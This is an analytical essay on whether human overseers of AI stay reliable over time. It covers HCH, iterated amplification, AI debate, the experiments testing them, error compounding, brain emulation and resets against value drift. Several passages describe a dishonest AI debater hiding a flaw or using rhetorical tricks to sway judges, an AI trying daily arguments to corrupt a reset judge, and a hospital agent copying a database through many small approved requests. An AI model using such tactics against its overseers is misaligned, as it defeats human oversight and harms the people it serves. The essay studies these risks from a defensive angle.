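The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single answer to what someone would want after ideal reflection. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand, and warns that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. This version may have discovered something valuable, or it may have simply become an alien that started out as Carlsmith.

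The order of events could also matter. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their ideal self would read it. Whether or not they read it, they would later be glad of their choice. If values are whatever the right kind of reflection produces, no further fact shows which version of the person is correct.

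There is also no obvious point at which the reflection should stop. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for 1,000 years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. More time would help if every version of him eventually reached the same values, but otherwise it may only make their values diverge further.

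Christiano grants much of this. He regards an idealised self as a useful guide for people who are too busy avoiding disaster or competing with one another to think clearly. But he expects small steps of idealisation to lose their value fairly quickly once they have fixed the most obvious problems, because people then face hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best. He says even the simplest steps involve value judgments, since a person has conflicting desires and each process may favour some over others.

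Carlsmith's objection would apply fully even to a mind that never tired, lapsed or went mad. Part of it is empirical, because people might agree far more than he fears. Researchers could give the same person's arguments to different groups in different orders and see whether the groups' views converged, but such a study could cover only months or years. Even if the groups agreed, a different method of reflection might still have led everyone to different conclusions.

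Complete agreement may not be necessary for every decision. Carlsmith points out that almost none of his plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can reject those options without choosing between the selves. An AI could also reject any action that a person would condemn after nearly any reasonable process of reflection. That would rule out wiping a patient's records for no reason, but it probably wouldn't settle what to do with a galaxy, the kind of question that led people to propose centuries of reflection.

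## Can many short-lived judges replace one long-lasting judge?

If nobody can think reliably for centuries, one alternative is to divide the work among many people who each think for an hour or a day. None of them would have time to get lonely or slowly change their values. But they could replace one person's long reflection only if hard questions can be split into small pieces, and if the judges' mistakes don't pile up when someone combines the pieces.

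### One question, thousands of copies

HCH, the imagined tree of people mentioned earlier, is the extreme version of this idea. A person gets a question and a short time, say an hour, to answer it. They can write down subquestions and immediately receive the answers that a copy of them would give under the same conditions. Each copy can ask subquestions too, so the tree can grow as large as needed.

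In an online discussion of HCH, one researcher used the example of deciding where to buy a house. There may be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of things to check about each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. Copies of the buyer could divide up the search like this:

1. One copy checks one feature of one neighbourhood, such as how safe it is.
2. Another copy reads all the reports on that neighbourhood and forms an overall opinion.
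3. Other copies compare neighbourhoods two at a time, as in a knockout tournament.
4. The original buyer hears which neighbourhood won.

With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features to check, the search takes 180,000 checks, 6,000 overall opinions and 5,999 comparisons. If each of these tasks took an hour, one person would need about 96 working years. The copies, working in parallel, could finish in 15 hours, with one hour for the checks, one for the overall opinions and 13 for the rounds of the tournament. No copy would work for more than an hour.

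House-hunting suits this method because most of the features can be checked separately. The method works less well when features interact. A long commute hardly matters to a buyer who is about to start working from home, but the copy who measures the commute might not know that. The copies also have to decide how much to pay for extra safety, and since they are all the same person, they will all apply the same values.

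### Is that the same as thinking for a long time?

Researchers have often described HCH as a way to get the benefits of one person thinking for a very long time. One sceptic saw no reason to expect those benefits, and compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which the total amount of thinking is huge but nobody thinks for long.

They discussed a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. An owner who studied the relevant law for a year might write a good one. It is much less clear that a vast number of copies of the owner could do so if each worked for only an hour, since no single copy would ever learn the law. Defenders of HCH replied that the comparison with long thought didn't have to be literally true. It would be enough for their purposes if a large team of non-experts could do as well as an expert.

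Christiano, who devised HCH, said that the comparison was what he had in mind "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. He also thought it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and saw HCH as one way to make the phrase more precise. He said people tend to presume that the long-lived thinker would keep good values, but that neither HCH nor a person who lived for 10,000 years would do so automatically.

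That concession matters because it is easy to compare HCH with a long-lasting judge who never goes wrong, and the evidence on drift gives little reason to expect one. HCH's tree of short-lived thinkers could have serious faults and still be safer than a real long-lasting judge.

### Training an AI to imitate the tree

Nobody can hire 192,000 copies of themselves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI to give roughly the answers that such a tree would give. They call it iterated amplification, and it repeats four steps:

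1. A person takes a question, breaks it into subquestions, gets answers to them from the current AI, and combines these into a final answer.
2. A second AI learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. The second AI takes over the person's part and, with the first AI's help, answers many more questions.
4. The first AI learns to give those final answers directly.

At first the AI's answers are random, so the person can only answer questions they could answer alone. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the AI then learns too. If the process works, the AI ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of the person.

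Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person. In one task, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle up to 63 times. The algorithm would split 40 shuffles into two sets of 20, then each 20 into two sets of 10, and so on. The AI learned all five tasks and needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

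These results show that the training can work when someone already knows how to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems. Their example of a real problem is comparing two designs for a city's transport system. People could estimate costs and passenger numbers separately, but someone would still have to decide which risks are acceptable and whose journeys matter most.

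Even if each task is short, one judge may have to work for a long time. At five minutes each, 24,000 examples would take one person a working year, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. An employer could share the work among many people, but the AI would learn from a mixture of their standards.

### Letting two AIs argue

Debate reduces the judge's work in a different way. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them was more truthful and useful. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

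Suppose two AIs are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument about the disputed point and doesn't have to compare every beach and hotel in both places.

Debate can save a judge a lot of work. Suppose an AI claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and says which one is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

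Irving and colleagues apply the same reasoning to long simulations. In principle, two AIs could argue about what a simulated person would conclude after 1,000 years of thought. That is about 526 million minutes, so halving the disputed period 29 times would narrow the disagreement to about one minute. The judge would then have to check whether one state of a mind leads to another a minute later, which no human could do unaided. Even if someone could, the debate would establish only what the person would conclude, and that conclusion could be wrong.

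The halving method also fails when the simulation includes chance, because a dishonest AI could pick the random events so that each step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate that can handle chance. These versions also drop the original theory's unrealistic assumption that the honest AI could carry out exponentially long calculations.

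### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought (2018) set out to test whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting them into pieces for workers who "don't know the big picture", an approach it called factored cognition.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each programmer read the notes and code that earlier participants had left, added to them, and handed over to someone new. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work.

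The relay took 12 hours of work per solution, while a single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. That comparison may overstate the relay's inefficiency, because the volunteers were spread thinly. The average puzzle received 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

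The details of what went wrong are more useful than the score. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same person made good progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On another puzzle, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

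Better notes would help with this, but they can also mislead. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* mentions an experiment in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Those who received a theory of how the tool worked could do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

Ought (2020) later tested judges who each saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to be right, and the whole claim failed if any step looked weak.

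Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the more detailed arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the method correctly classified 34 of 49 claims (69%). It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose that scoring rule after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67%, so 69% is probably optimistic.

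The judges found it especially hard to notice missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, but no short quotation made it clear. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which shows inconsistency between people but not whether any one judge became less consistent over time.

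### People as judges of AI debates

Tests of debate with human judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and suggests that debate works best when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. Without that advantage, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge the question with no debate.

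Carro and colleagues gave human judges claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and picked again. Other judges questioned a single AI that argued for one side, whether or not that side was right.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
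| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took part in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right. Although this group improved, its final accuracy was not clearly better than tossing a coin.

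*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a higher figure, 70.1%, for people who judged debates about COVID-19. The researchers recruited some people with mainstream views and others with sceptical ones. The two studies used different claims and different people, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence of which kind of debate works better.

Debaters can also exploit judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to decide who was guilty in a detective story after reading a debate between two AIs. In some debates, the researchers made one side use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2, whether or not it was accusing the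 right person. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also look for tricks that worked.

Each person in the experiments by Carro and by Liu judged only one debate. This prevented one verdict from affecting the next, but it also means the studies provide no evidence about fatigue, such as whether a judge would do much worse on the fortieth debate of the day than on the first.

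### When a vote helps

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy for poor judges. Suppose each judge is wrong in 5% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. A panel of three gives the wrong verdict only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose that all the judges make the same mistake in 1% of cases, and their other errors are unrelated. A panel of three is then wrong about 1.5% of the time. A panel of a thousand would still be wrong 1% of the time, because extra votes can't remove an error that every judge makes. If the judges share all their errors, a panel of any size is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single judge.

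HCH is prone to shared mistakes because its members are copies of one person. A vote among copies may remove careless slips, but not a prejudice or a knowledge gap they all have. Different people should share fewer mistakes, though they still share some. In the film-review experiment, the average judge leaned toward believing most steps, including ones the experts had written to be false.

The rhetorical tricks are worse, because they push all the judges in the same direction. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time when both sides argue plainly, and a trick by the dishonest side lowers this to 51.4%. If 101 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time without the trick and only about 61% of the time with it. If the trick lowered individual accuracy below 50%, adding more judges would make the panel less accurate.

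Talking before the vote can spread mistakes too. Carro and colleagues tested both AI models and people as judges, and had some panels discuss the case first. In panels of similar judges, a minority who started with the right answer gave way more often than a minority who started with the wrong one. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed. So it may be safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion and to choose a diverse panel.

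### How mistakes travel up a tree

A tree of questions can go wrong in many more places than a single verdict. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions, down to three levels below the top, for a total of 1,111 questions. If each judge is wrong 1% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of a tree with no mistakes is 0.99¹¹¹¹. The table compares this with a tree in which three people vote on every question.

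| Who answers each question | Chance of no mistakes anywhere |
|---|---|
| One judge | about 1 in 70,000 |
| Three judges with unrelated mistakes | 72% |
| Three judges who share a tenth of their mistakes | 25% |

Voting helps a great deal here, but a small amount of shared error uses up much of the benefit.

Not every mistake matters, of course. If a copy is wrong about the parks in one neighbourhood, the buyer will probably choose the same house. Let e be the chance that someone makes a mistake of their own, b the number of subquestions, and s the chance that a wrong subanswer misleads the person who receives it. Then, as long as errors are fairly rare,

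error at one level ≈ e + b × s × error at the level below

If e = 1%, b = 10 and one wrong subanswer in 20 misleads the person above, the error rate levels off at about 2%, however deep the tree is. If one in five misleads them, the error rate rises from 1% at the bottom to 3%, 7% and 15% on the next three levels, and keeps roughly doubling. So a deep tree is only safe if the people in it are good at noticing when a subanswer looks wrong. A single long-lived thinker is in much the same position, because they have to repair mistakes faster than they make them.

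EleutherAI, a research group, measured the effect in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When the model did nested arithmetic one step at a time, it got 66% of problems right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem helped at every level, even though errors accumulated. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but a tree of small steps can still be more accurate than answering the whole problem at once, even when the tree is unreliable.

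The film-review experiment rejected a claim if any single step looked weak. This rule kept out nearly all the false claims, but it can also reject sound arguments, especially long ones. If judges wrongly doubted 5% of good steps, an argument with four good steps would fail about 19% of the time, and one with 100 would almost never pass.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes an argument contains a mistake that neither side can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

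Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. An honest AI can run a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be far too hard. If only one claim is false and the honest AI can challenge only one, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge will check a true claim and side with the dishonest AI.

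Even a thousand fresh judges couldn't fix this, because each would see a true claim and correctly call it true. The problem here is how the argument was split up. Someone who considered the whole question might simply run the test.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes different rules. The first AI still splits up the problem, but the second now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to point to the false one. The first AI then has to challenge one of those estimates. In the example, the second AI could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the first AI doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't pick out an estimate that it would gain by challenging, so hiding the flaw doesn't help it.

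Under these rules, an honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent. But the proof assumes the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the main conclusion. Some important arguments may not be stable. The theory also assumes judges answer the final, simple question correctly, and the experiments with people suggest that this is hard when the question isn't about arithmetic.

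It is hard to say how often the problem would come up in practice. One researcher working on these methods thought the problem was a big obstacle to using them on AI systems of unlimited ability, but saw little sign yet that it mattered for systems only modestly better than people.

### What a fresh judge doesn't know

Short shifts are a good way to limit fatigue, and someone who serves for a week can't drift for 30 years as some Supreme Court justices did. Very short service might also help reviewers catch rare harms, because someone who sees only 20 requests has little time to learn that nearly all of them are safe. But in Anthropic's experiment, even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session usually let it through, so being fresh isn't enough to make someone a good reviewer.

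Replacing people also doesn't stop a group's standards from drifting. If each new judge learns the job from the previous one, a small change can pass from judge to judge, just as the faulty line of code passed through 41 programmers. To prevent this, new judges would have to learn from something fixed, such as the original anchor cases. They would still come from a society whose values change, unless they were copies of one person saved at one moment.

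Rapid replacement also limits how skilled judges can become. A judge who leaves after ten minutes, or even a week, can't gain the kind of experience the English mammogram experts have. An AI could supply some of the missing knowledge, but the judge would then depend on the kind of system they were supposed to check.

Some harms are also invisible to anyone who sees only one piece of the work. Suppose the hospital's agent asks to send a patient's record to an outside clinic. A reviewer may rightly approve this, since hospitals do it every day. But if the agent makes 10,000 such requests and a different person reviews each one, each reviewer could make a reasonable decision while the agent copies the hospital's entire database.

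Software could count the requests and raise an alarm, but only if someone had thought of that pattern in advance. To catch unexpected patterns, the hospital would need some reviewers who followed the same agent for months. Those reviewers could become complacent and their standards could drift, so it would make sense to have newcomers judge a sample of the same requests without seeing the earlier verdicts.

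## Would an emulated human stay sane and keep the same values?

Experienced judges may have drifted, but the fresh ones who could replace them don't know the work. A whole-brain emulation might avoid this trade-off, because its operators could save a copy of an experienced person on a good day and start every shift from that copy. Whether this would work depends on how much of people's tendency to tire and change comes from the body and how much would be copied with the mind.

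### The state of brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

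Nobody has emulated a human, or even a fly. The largest complete brain map so far covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*), whereas a human brain has 86 billion. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a virtual body towards food but largely lacks learning and hormones. A wiring map shows how many connections two neurons share but not how strong each one is (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, but warns that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes this estimate and adds that it seems to describe a generic brain that can't learn, not a copy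 of a particular person.

An overseer who serves for years has to learn. According to the same memo, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a plan to emulate people quickly, compares such a copy to H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery.

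To do better, engineers would need the rules by which connections change over hours and days. Researchers know little about these rules, partly because the most detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue and so can capture it only once. According to the memo, small chemical changes, such as those caused by antidepressants or sedatives, affect people's emotions and memory. A copy with slightly wrong rules might therefore have a recognisable but altered personality, like the original after years of taking a drug, or it might be "effectively drunk or insane" from the start.

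Small errors of this kind could take years to show. A test lasting a subjective century would take 20 calendar years at the memo's top speed of five times real time, and would cost about $7 billion at its estimated running cost of $40,000 an hour.

### Why would anyone want an emulated overseer?

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) argues that emulation shows how a more capable mind could be loyal to a less capable one. If you scanned your brain and ran the copy faster than your brain runs, the copy would probably still care about you, your family and your projects. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks some people's copies could be almost perfectly loyal.

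The plan in the 2023 dialogue is to have emulated researchers work on AI alignment. Other proposals try to make these researchers more productive, but this one would only run them faster. One participant thinks human minds are easier to supervise because people roughly understand how they work and can recognise when something is seriously wrong. That is a good reason to prefer a human mind for a year's work, but a weaker one for 1,000 years' work, because nobody has seen how a human mind fails after that long.

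*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether a copied person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulated brain, and will have spent far more effort testing the model. A faithful copy also keeps the original's faults. One commenter on Wyeth's proposal worries about copying people who are charming but care about nobody else. Wyeth suggests copying more than ten people, so that the decent ones can band together against the others.

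Even decent copies of a person may not stay loyal to a shared goal. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want their own happiness, so two copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursues its own. They expect designers to have more control over the goals of purpose-built AI than over those of an emulated human.

### What would come along with the mind?

An emulator could remove some causes of poor judgment completely, but others are part of how a human mind works.

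| Cause | Could the operators remove it? |
|---|---|
| Hunger, illness and pain | Yes, by simulating a healthy body |
| Ageing tissue | Yes, by leaving the ageing out of the simulation |
| Lost sleep | Mostly, by scheduling enough simulated sleep or starting from a rested copy |
| Boredom and wandering attention | Only by changing the work or shortening the shifts |
| Loneliness | Only by providing company that thinks at a similar speed |
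| Habit, complacency and shifting standards | Only by limiting what the copy learns or erasing it afterwards |
| Finite memory | Not while the copy keeps the structure of a human brain |

A faithful emulation would still get sleepy, because sleepiness arises in the brain. The operators couldn't safely leave sleep out, since the brain uses it to consolidate memories. But they could run the copy faster while it slept, and a second copy could take over before the first had to work a 24-hour shift like the junior doctors in the hospital studies.

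Complacency doesn't depend on tiredness, so an emulated human would probably still become complacent. An emulated reviewer who saw one harmful request in 1,000 would learn, as a person does, that nearly all requests are safe, and would have the same reasons to skim.

Memory is harder to predict. After 10,000 years, an emulation would have about 250 times as much experience as a 40-year-old, but no more synapses to store it in. Older memories would presumably fade or blur, as people's do now. A searchable diary could preserve the facts of an old case, though perhaps not why one consideration seemed much more important than another.

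### Thinking faster than everyone else

A fast emulation could become extremely lonely. Wyeth grants that someone could destroy a copy's loyalty by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane", but thinks any basically competent scheme would avoid this.

At that speed, the emulation would wait nearly a week for a reply that took a person one minute to write. Weekly meetings with human managers would be about 190 years apart for the emulation. It could live through the length of the Mars-500 mission in 75 minutes of outside time, before anyone outside noticed that something was wrong.

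Giving the copy colleagues, friends and surroundings that run at the same speed would probably prevent the worst isolation, as Wyeth argues. But the group would have hardly any contact with ordinary people, and the evidence on closed groups suggests that its members could shift one another's standards in the same direction. Slowing everyone down would restore that contact but give up much of the speed that made emulated researchers attractive.

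### Hanson's career limit

Hanson expects emulated workers to have short lives or limited careers. Most would be "spurs", copies that a worker makes for one task and that end or retire within hours. Spurs would cut the cost of work by a factor of two or three, presumably because employers wouldn't pay for their evenings and nights, but employers would lose whatever each spur had learned.

Emulations that kept working would eventually have to retire as well. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson puts their useful career at perhaps a subjective century, while the summary of *The Age of Em* gives a few centuries. He argues this is because brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as experience fits them to particular surroundings. When the work changes, younger copies learn the new version faster and take over.

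The limit Hanson describes is on competitiveness, and he does not predict that the older copies would go mad. A retired emulation might be like a sane, pleasant engineer who is an expert on machines that nobody uses any more.

Hanson makes a similar argument about software. He thinks that each time engineers change a program they make it less flexible, until they have to throw it away. He still argued in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) that large programs inevitably rot. Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), arguing that old programs usually fail because people have stopped updating them while the systems around them changed. If minds work the same way, an overseer who kept learning might stay useful for much longer than a century.

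Neither view of software is strong evidence about brains. Older people tend to have more settled personalities, and the older adults in the coloured-dots experiment were more inclined to repeat their previous answers. But in a living person, decades of experience always come with decades of physical ageing, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. An emulation whose tissue never aged would give researchers their first chance to separate the two.

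Inflexibility might help an overseer keep the same values, but it would also make them worse at judging new kinds of AI. Their verdicts could then become less and less useful even if their standards never changed.

Emulation would also allow the long experiment this subject lacks. Hanson notes that emulated workers could foresee their futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. An organisation could likewise run several copies ahead of the one it relied on and see when their judgment began to fail. A trial of 1,000 subjective years would take one year at the speed Hanson expects, but 200 years at five times real time. If the trial went badly, some copies might suffer for much of it.

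### Perfect storage

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, examines how an institution could keep its goals for millions of years. It mostly discusses purpose-built AI but also mentions brain emulations, and many of its methods would work on any digital mind.

Digital error correction deals with damage to the stored copy. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the value that most copies share. The table shows how many errors would remain if each bit independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at the next check. It uses the earlier memo's estimate that a description of a person's synapses takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits.

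| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected wrong bits in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 17 billion |
| 3 | about 3 in a trillion | about 50,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 quadrillion | about 0.2 |

Each extra pair of copies makes errors hundreds of thousands of times rarer, so near-perfect storage is affordable. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the mind from fires and earthquakes.

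None of this stops an emulated mind from changing as it runs. If the emulation reads a clever argument and stops caring about patients, the computer has still carried out every step correctly, so error correction has nothing to repair. Finnveden and colleagues think that if a mind's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, those values might occasionally shift as it learns.

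Wyeth also expects that an emulation would tend to drift from its original's way of thinking over time, and would have to keep studying the original just to remember what that person wanted. Wyeth suspects that near-perfect loyalty eventually decays into caring a little, or perhaps something worse.

### Starting again every morning

Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly returning a digital mind to an earlier saved state that its supervisors have tested thoroughly. To see why this reset could help, suppose an emulated judge has a 0.1% chance each day of becoming corrupted in a way that never wears off. The chance that the judge is still sound after n days is

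0.999ⁿ

This is 69% after one year and 2.6% after ten. After a century it is about 1 in 7 quadrillion.

A reset removes any corruption that has occurred since the operators saved the copy. If they reset the judge every evening, it starts each morning sound, and the chance of corruption each day stays at 0.1% for as long as the system runs. If they reset it less often, a corrupted judge can do harm for longer.

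| Time between resets | Share of days on which the judge is corrupted | Corrupted days per century |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.1% | about 37 |
| 30 days | 1.5% | about 560 |
| One year | 16% | about 5,900 |
| Ten years | 73% | about 26,800 |
| No resets for a century | 97% | about 35,500 |

The 0.1% figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the real rate. The benefit of resets also depends on what a corrupted judge can do in a day. Resets don't reduce the chance that corruption happens at least once, so the chance of getting through the first year without a bad day is still 69%. If the judge approves research grants, someone can reverse the decisions from 37 bad days a century. If one approval could let an AI system cause a catastrophe, even daily resets would leave almost no chance of a safe century.

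Resets are also less effective if an AI system corrupts the judge on purpose than if corruption happens at random. Suppose the AI could try a new argument on the judge each day, with a 0.1% chance that any one argument works. After 1,000 days, there is a 63% chance that it has found one that does. The judge never grows suspicious because each reset erases their memory of the failed attempts, which the AI still remembers. Once an argument works, the AI can use it again, because each reset restores the same vulnerable judge.

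An outside record of every attempt would help. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest building simple AI systems to recognise harmful arguments and keep them away from the judge. But these systems would catch only arguments that someone had already found harmful.

### What does a reset judge forget?

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constant resets would make it impossible to act competently in the world. A judge reset each evening would not remember the hospital's agent from previous days, so the judge could never notice that the agent had been copying the patient database for months.

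The judge could leave notes for the next day, but a corrupted judge might write misleading ones. Let p be the daily chance of new corruption and c the chance that a corrupted judge's notes corrupt the next day's judge. In the long run, the share of days on which the judge is corrupted is

p / (1 − c + pc)

If p = 0.1% and notes pass corruption on half the time, this share rises to only 0.2%. If they pass it on 99% of the time, it rises to about 9%. Short factual notes that others can check would therefore be safer than long explanations of how to think about a case.

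A saved judge's knowledge would also go out of date. A judge saved in 2050 and restarted in 3050 would need to learn 1,000 years of history, technology and law before deciding anything. If the briefing took one week for each decade, it would last 700 days. At the same 0.1% daily risk, the judge would have only about a 50% chance of still being sound by the end. Whoever wrote the briefing would also have great influence over the verdict.

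Finnveden and colleagues propose giving several fresh copies of an emulated human the same facts and arguments in different orders. The copies can advise on how to brief one another, then compare their conclusions. In a trial, for example, if the copies that read the prosecution's case first convict and the others acquit, the verdict depended on the order of presentation, which should not have mattered.

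Comparing copies can't reveal a mistake that every copy makes. If the original person knew nothing about fish and assumed that they couldn't suffer, every copy might start with the same assumption, whatever order it read the evidence in. As with majority voting, adding copies helps only with errors they don't share. Resetting a copy would restore the assumption, even if the copy had since corrected it.

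Losing a day's experience may be acceptable for monitoring, but it is a much more serious problem for deliberation. Anyone who reflects for 1,000 years is supposed to end up with views they didn't have at the start, and a daily reset would erase their progress toward those views.

### Has the judge drifted or learned something?

An institution that wanted to undo only the bad changes would have to tell them from the good ones. In the comments on Wyeth's proposal, one commenter doubted that a fast copy would keep its original's values, since the commenter's own values had changed in ten years. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly circular, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. Asking the earlier self would be more informative, and that self might be horrified by what they would become after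 several centuries.

Nobody can ask their earlier self today, but a saved copy could answer. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that a better-informed version of a mind has drifted:

- Its wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- An earlier version hears a fair summary of its reasoning and is confident that it has broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken.
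- Its conclusions depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it agrees should be irrelevant.

Harry Blackmun's change of mind about the death penalty shows how hard these signs would be to interpret. In 1972 he was still voting to uphold it, but by 1994 he rejected it altogether. If a copy of him saved in 1972 heard only about his later position, it might conclude that something had gone wrong. If it also heard about the cases in between, it might come to agree with him, but it would then have been through much the same process as the man it was supposed to be checking.

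The operators could show the cases to ten copies of Blackmun in ten different orders. If all ten ended up against the death penalty, the change probably came from the cases rather than their order. The change could still be wrong, because every copy would share whatever made Blackmun receptive to those cases. If the copies disagreed, the operators would know that his final view depended partly on chance, but they wouldn't know which copy to believe.

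Summaries are another problem because, as Finnveden and colleagues warn, they can easily make a good decision sound terrible by leaving out crucial information. The earlier version would therefore need strong evidence before calling a change corruption, but the more evidence it required, the more real corruption it would miss.

An institution that feared drift above all else could avoid these difficulties by refusing to examine unsettling ideas. Finnveden and colleagues say that it could even halt philosophical progress. That might keep an overseer's values the same for a very long time, but it would defeat the purpose of a long reflection and lock in any mistakes in the original values.

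### Supervisors who have seen less

A less drastic option is to let some copies gain experience while others with much less experience supervise them. In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, a researcher thinks about a problem for a long time, and copies who spend far less time on it have to approve each new insight or design. The supervisors may not understand every detail, but they can block anything that looks catastrophic.

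This greatly reduces the supervisors' exposure. A supervisor who spent one hour reviewing each year of a thinker's work would need only 1,000 hours, or about 125 working days, to cover 1,000 years. At a 0.1% risk per day worked, the supervisor would have an 88% chance of staying sound throughout, while the thinker would have almost no chance of doing so. But an hour is very little time to find a mistake in a year's reasoning.

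A supervisor restored from the original saved state would also measure how far the thinker had moved in total. The series of minds described earlier could drift without limit because each version approved the next, which had moved only 0.01 units. If the original would accept at most 0.05 units of total change, it would object to every version after the fifth. It would also object to real moral progress beyond that limit, so somebody would have to decide when to overrule it.

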